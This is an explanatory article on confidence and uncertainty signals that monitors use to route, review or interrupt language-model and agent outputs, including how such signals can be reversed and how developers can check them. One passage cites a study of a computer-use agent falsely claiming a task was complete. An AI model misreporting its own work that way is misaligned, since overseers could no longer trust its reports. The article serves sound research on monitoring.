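A reversed signal does harm when a program acts on it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a monitor sends the 100 least confident answers to a person and accepts the other 900. With a useful signal, those 100 might include 50 errors. A random selection would include about 20, and a selection based on a reversed signal perhaps only 10.

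| Signal | Errors in the batch of 100 | Error rate of the 900 accepted | Accuracy if a stronger model answers the batch instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50 | 16.7% | 82.5% |
| Random choice | 20 | 20.0% | 80.4% |
| Reversed | 10 | 21.1% | 79.7% |

With the reversed signal, the person does as much work as under random review but finds half as many errors. If the person corrects them all, 190 errors remain, still fewer than the 200 without review. But the answers the monitor accepts as safe are slightly worse than the model's average.

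The harm grows when a program abstains on many questions. Suppose it shows users only the more confident half of the 1,000 answers. With a useful signal, 40 of those 500 answers might be wrong (8%), compared with 100 (20%) if the program chose at random and 140 (28%) with a reversed signal. In the reversed case, 88% of the withheld answers would be right, but only 72% of those shown.

Routing can produce lower accuracy than having no monitor. The last column of the table assumes that the stronger model corrects 60% of the first model's errors but gets wrong 10% of the questions the first model answered correctly. On a batch with 10 errors and 90 right answers, it corrects 6 answers and spoils 9, so accuracy falls below the original 80% despite the extra cost. Even a signal in the right direction doesn't guarantee a gain. In Ding's routing test, the more expensive model was less accurate than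 a cheaper one.

Overconfidence causes a different problem. If the monitor reviews answers with a confidence below 80% and the model nearly always states 95%, almost nothing gets reviewed. Reviewing a fixed share of the least confident answers solves this when the ranking is good, but if the ranking is reversed, the reviewed answers are more likely to be right than the ones the monitor skips.

### Coding agents are overconfident rather than reversed

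Much of the recent evidence about monitors concerns *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software problems that required changes to several files. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests.

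The researchers asked for this estimate before the work started and again when the fix was complete. In a third version, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | True success rate | Average estimate for the complete fix | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, complete fix | AUROC, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
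| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high, but they were not reversed, since all nine AUROCs were above 0.5. The AUROCs were imprecise, though. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the confidence interval for the complete fix ran from 0.46 to 0.70, so the signal may have been no better than chance.

Claude's doubts during the work were no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The AUROC of these estimates dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance level.

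Automatic acceptance was safer when the models looked for bugs. Across the three models, 72% of the failing fixes received an estimate of at least 70% in the standard review, compared with 45% in the bug-finding review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell almost equally for working fixes (11 points) and failing ones (12 points). A simple recalibration of the standard estimates would have helped more. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failing fixes than for working ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

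### Reflection raises confidence in failing runs

Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a bad plan. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stated its confidence at every step and reconsidered its action whenever that confidence fell below a threshold. On simulated household tasks in text, reflection often raised confidence more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded.

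Successful runs usually started with high confidence, so their confidence had little room to rise. The confidence itself was not reversed, since the final stated confidence under the full method had an AUROC of 0.97 on the household tasks and 0.89 on a simulated shopping site.

A monitor that treated the *increase* in confidence as a good sign would do worse, since larger increases tended to go with failure. The reflection still helped overall, turning 14.3% of the basic agent's failures into successes and 3.6% of its successes into failures.

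### Early confidence in long tasks

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early a monitor can detect failure. They ran five open-weight models on three sets of difficult research questions, giving each run a search engine and up to 80 tool calls. The AUROC of stated confidence, averaged across models and question sets, was about 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end.

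In one test, GLM-5.1 checked GLM-4.7's unfinished runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. The runs were on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Progress through the run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, external monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The early values are weak but not reversed. A likely reason is that the agents often change direction. Across the five models, 87% of BrowseComp runs contained at least one clear change of approach, so early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped. On GLM-4.7's hardest questions, the AUROC was 0.49 just before the last change and 0.74 five steps after it.

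The wording of the confidence question could also have contributed. In the main experiment, the model rated whether its next search would find useful information, not whether its final answer would be right. But Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, and one model showed the same rise near the end with both.

The early signal was little help in deciding when to intervene. Halfway through, a monitor that flagged every run with confidence below 0.9 caught 96% of the failures, but only because it flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the runs, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. With a similar number of steps, restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway.

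Early confidence was more useful for command-line agents, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Their actions change files, so they can't abandon an approach as easily as search agents can.

### Real reversals among the research agents

The same study contains a strong reversal in perplexity. The table compares stated confidence at the last step with perplexity averaged over all steps of the run. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

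| Model | Average perplexity: BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | HLE | Final stated confidence, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 to 0.90 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

DeepSeek's failed runs had lower average perplexity than its successful ones on all three sets. The runs are not independent, because each model attempted each question eight times. Even if each question counted as only one observation, the standard error would be about 0.03 to 0.05. The BrowseComp-zh value would then be more than 6 standard errors below 0.5, and the other two values would be about 2.5 and 3 standard errors below it.

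The cause is unclear. Repeated failed searches may contribute, because similar queries are easy to predict but also a sign of trouble. How the monitor combines the steps does matter. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek's perplexity at the last step alone had an AUROC of 0.75.

A run's *lowest* perplexity was also a reversed signal in several settings, which run length could explain. Each extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If failing runs are longer, as Mehtiyev and Assunção found for coding agents, they will tend to have lower minimums and look more confident. They will also tend to have higher maximums, which makes a run's highest perplexity more useful for detecting failures.

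### Detecting a failure and correcting it

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) tested 14 signals based on token probabilities in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. A classifier that combined the signals over a complete run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.71 for Qwen3.6-35B. These signals were useful and pointed in the right direction. In *CURA* (2026), the best token-probability signal reached an AUROC of 0.687 at detecting a computer-use agent's false claims that a task was complete. Several signals based only on the agent's behavior did better.

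In AppWorld, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.44 for Qwen, which is a possible reversal but not an established one. The study covers 1,864 runs in six combinations of agent and benchmark. If the runs were evenly divided, the standard error would be about 0.03, and 0.44 would be less than two standard errors below 0.5.

Li and colleagues then tried four kinds of correction at every step but the last of each run, letting the agent finish the run after each correction. P(True) detected failing runs poorly, but it was more consistently related to where a correction would help than any other signal, including the best failure detectors.

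Intervening in a successful run can also break it. Correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of correction. A monitor that intervenes can therefore cause new failures when it mistakes good runs for bad ones, unlike a monitor that only sends answers to a reviewer.

### Why flipping the sign is unsafe

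Flipping a reversed signal fixes it only where the signal stays reversed. For the research agents, flipping average perplexity would give DeepSeek-V3.2 AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.73 but would lower Qwen3.5-122B's to 0.27–0.32.

A single model's signal can also change direction between tasks. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on two sets of factual questions. The model's sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.33 on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. Flipping the signal would raise the PopQA score to 0.67 but lower the TriviaQA score to 0.26. Another model, Ministral-3-8B, scored 0.87 on PopQA without a flip.

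Changing the prompt can have the same effect. When Guo and colleagues deleted one instruction from the default P(True) prompt, the average AUROC on TriviaQA rose from below 0.5 to well above it. A developer who flipped the score for the first prompt would probably be wrong to flip it for the second. In the medical tests by Fazla and colleagues, a developer would have to know which questions lacked a correct option before deciding whether to flip the score.

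The direction of an uncertainty signal is also unstable in a related problem, deciding when an agent should use extra computation. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether token entropy predicted the benefit of trying out several actions before choosing one. A positive correlation means the extra computation helped more when the model was uncertain.

| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
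|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

These correlations concern the value of extra computation, so a negative one does not mean that the signal's AUROC for correctness is below 0.5. But they show how acting on uncertainty can backfire. Where the signal was strong, using it in the wrong direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points and made the agent do worse than with no extra computation.

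Li and colleagues explain the changes of sign with two kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be uncertain because it has several workable options, in which case trying them out helps. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case more attempts only build on the same gap. If p is the share of situations of the second kind, the correlation is roughly

ρ ≈ β − (α + β) · p

where β is the strength of the positive relationship in the first kind and α the strength of the negative one in the second. With α = β = 0.3, the correlation is +0.12 when p is 0.3 and −0.12 when p is 0.7. A model with different knowledge has a different p, so the sign can change even when the task doesn't.

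### How to check a signal

A developer first needs graded outputs from the deployment itself, because results from a public benchmark may not carry over. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a signal unrelated to correctness has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value below 0.42 is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding 100 errors takes about 500 graded answers if the model is wrong 20% of the time, and about 2,000 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

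Smaller tests can be almost useless for judging a confidence signal. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.821 for average token log-probability on 60 mathematics answers, but the confidence interval runs from 0.475, slightly worse than chance, to 1.000, a perfect ranking.

The developer should choose the test outputs at random. Answers that the monitor has already sent for review all have low confidence, so a test based only on those would miss the confident errors. For the same reason, *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* trains its method on steps chosen at random, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

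The next step is to compute the AUROC separately for each subject, question type and length range. This can expose a faulty test as well as a local reversal. In the original DeepSeek-R1 data from Cacioli, the AUROC was 0.504 on one part of the test and exactly 0.000 on the part with 72 free-text questions. An analyst who saw the 0.000 would have quickly found the recording error. Each group also needs enough wrong answers, since the AUROC has a standard error of 0.09 with 20 right and 20 wrong answers.

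For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports separate AUROCs for all steps pooled, for differences between tasks, and for attempts at the same task, much like Bulut's split. The strictest AUROC compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number, so neither task difficulty nor the agent's progress can produce the result.

The developer should compare the confidence signal's AUROC with that of answer length or, for an agent, the step number. If this simple count does as well, the signal may add nothing.

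The developer should also evaluate the monitor's decisions, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, whereas a monitor normally uses only one. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for business agents, judging any signal by which tasks it sends to a person. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a change in training lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of problem cases it caught from 0.778 to 0.811, with false alarms limited to 10%. The result was exploratory, and a version designed for a 5% limit caught fewer cases than before.

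The simplest way to test a review queue for a reversed signal is to have people review a random batch alongside the low-confidence one. If the low-confidence batch chosen by the reversed signal from the first table contains 10 errors in 100 answers and a random batch of the same size contains 20, the difference is about two standard errors. At the same error rates, 300 answers in each batch would raise it to about three and a half. This check doesn't require calculating AUROC and can run for as long as the monitor is in use.

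The developer should repeat the whole procedure after changing the model or prompt. Even if the direction stays the same, the old threshold may no longer fit, as Althoubi found when moving a combined signal between model families.

### Using a second model's surprise

A developer can also replace or supplement the signal. One inexpensive method uses another model's token probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, then computed the answer's perplexity under the second model:

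cross-model perplexity = P₂(y | x)^(−1/n)

Here P₂ is the second model's probability for an answer y of n tokens. If the first model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a second model that assigns most of its probability to 1941 will give "1942" a low probability, however confident the first model was. The second model only has to process the answer, which takes much less compute than generating a new one, and the method requires no graded examples.

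On MMLU, the average AUROC over 15 pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The best result came from pairing OLMo-7B with Qwen-7B as the second model, which raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90. The benefit was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On TriviaQA without supporting text, the first model's own entropy was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

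Gorbett and Jana also used the second model's surprise (cross-model perplexity) to decide when to pass a question to that model. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovered, averaged over every possible number of questions passed on. By their formula, random routing would score 0.5. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 and the first model's entropy scored 0.55.

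The method fails when both models make the same mistakes, because the second model then assigns the wrong answer a high probability. With Mistral-7B as the first model and Qwen-7B as the second, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. So this method needs the same checks as the signal it replaces. It also shares a weakness of ordinary perplexity: the second model may assign a correct answer a low probability because of its wording.

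Generating a second answer and comparing it with the first gave better results, with an average AUROC of 0.90 on school mathematics for pairs of models with clearly different ability. But models can also agree and be wrong. In 87% of cases, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed before starting work on whether a coding task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

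### Probes on internal states

A probe can use information that the model's words and token probabilities don't show. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity at the last token of its answer, using graded examples. They then gave the same answer to a second model, trained another classifier on that model's activity, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

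s₁ and s₂ are the error scores from the two models, and λ is a weight chosen on separate graded examples. The table gives the average AUROC on self-consistent errors over four models and two benchmarks, with the range in brackets.

| Probe | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.86) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.79) |
| Both models | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.93) | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.88) |

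Adding the second model helped in all 16 comparisons, and even the weakest probe did better than semantic entropy had on these errors.

The method works because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This may not hold for stronger models, or for multiple-choice questions, which have a limited number of wrong options. In Ding's small test, two models from different companies usually chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

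A larger second model helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.825 with the first model alone, 0.845 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama added, and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama added. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the first model. The method requires access to both models' internal activity, so a developer can't use it with most commercial services.

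A probe also has to learn the right target. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested five model variants on multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer had been replaced with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five variants, but the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether the wrong value would spoil the final answer.

The study also found that output entropy detected the replaced answers with an AUROC of only 0.308 in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, so the model looked more certain when its context contained an error. This AUROC measures how well entropy detects errors in the context, not in the final answer, but a monitor that used entropy to detect corrupted context would flag mostly clean cases.

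Acting on the probe's alarms had mixed results. Regenerating the earlier step that the probe flagged made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe scored as least suspicious corrected four answers and made none wrong. Four changed answers are too few to show that the method is safe.

### Learning the direction from labels

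With enough graded answers, a program can learn what each score means. Srey and colleagues trained a small neural network to convert a single confidence score s into

m(s) ≈ P(correct | s)

Unlike temperature scaling and isotonic regression, this network can give a low score a high probability, so it can correct a reversal. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-4B on PopQA, with the last column calculated by reversing the original scores:

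| Signal | Original | After mapping | After a simple flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Token entropy | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The mapping corrected three of the four reversed signals, but the fourth, semantic entropy, stayed below 0.5. The two good signals barely changed. The easiest fix for this model and benchmark would have been to use P(True) or stated confidence from the start.

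Mapping can't add information that the score lacks. Srey and colleagues prove that, for scores without ties,

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

where p is the share of right answers and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If half of the answers are right and I is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An AUROC of 0.30 therefore requires more information than one of 0.45, and a mapping has more to work with.

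The number of labels matters more for ranking than for calibration. For Ministral-3-8B on PopQA, mapping with all the available labels raised the average AUROC of ten signals by 2.7 percentage points. With 128 labels it rose by only 0.3 points, and with 64 it fell by 2.6 points. On TriviaQA, even eight labels improved calibration, but they lowered AUROC.

The learned mapping also depends on the task. Networks trained on SciQ reduced Ministral's average calibration error on PopQA by 18.6 percentage points but lowered its average AUROC by 6.0 points. A developer who uses the monitor on a new kind of question therefore needs new labels to find out whether a higher signal indicates a right answer or a wrong one.
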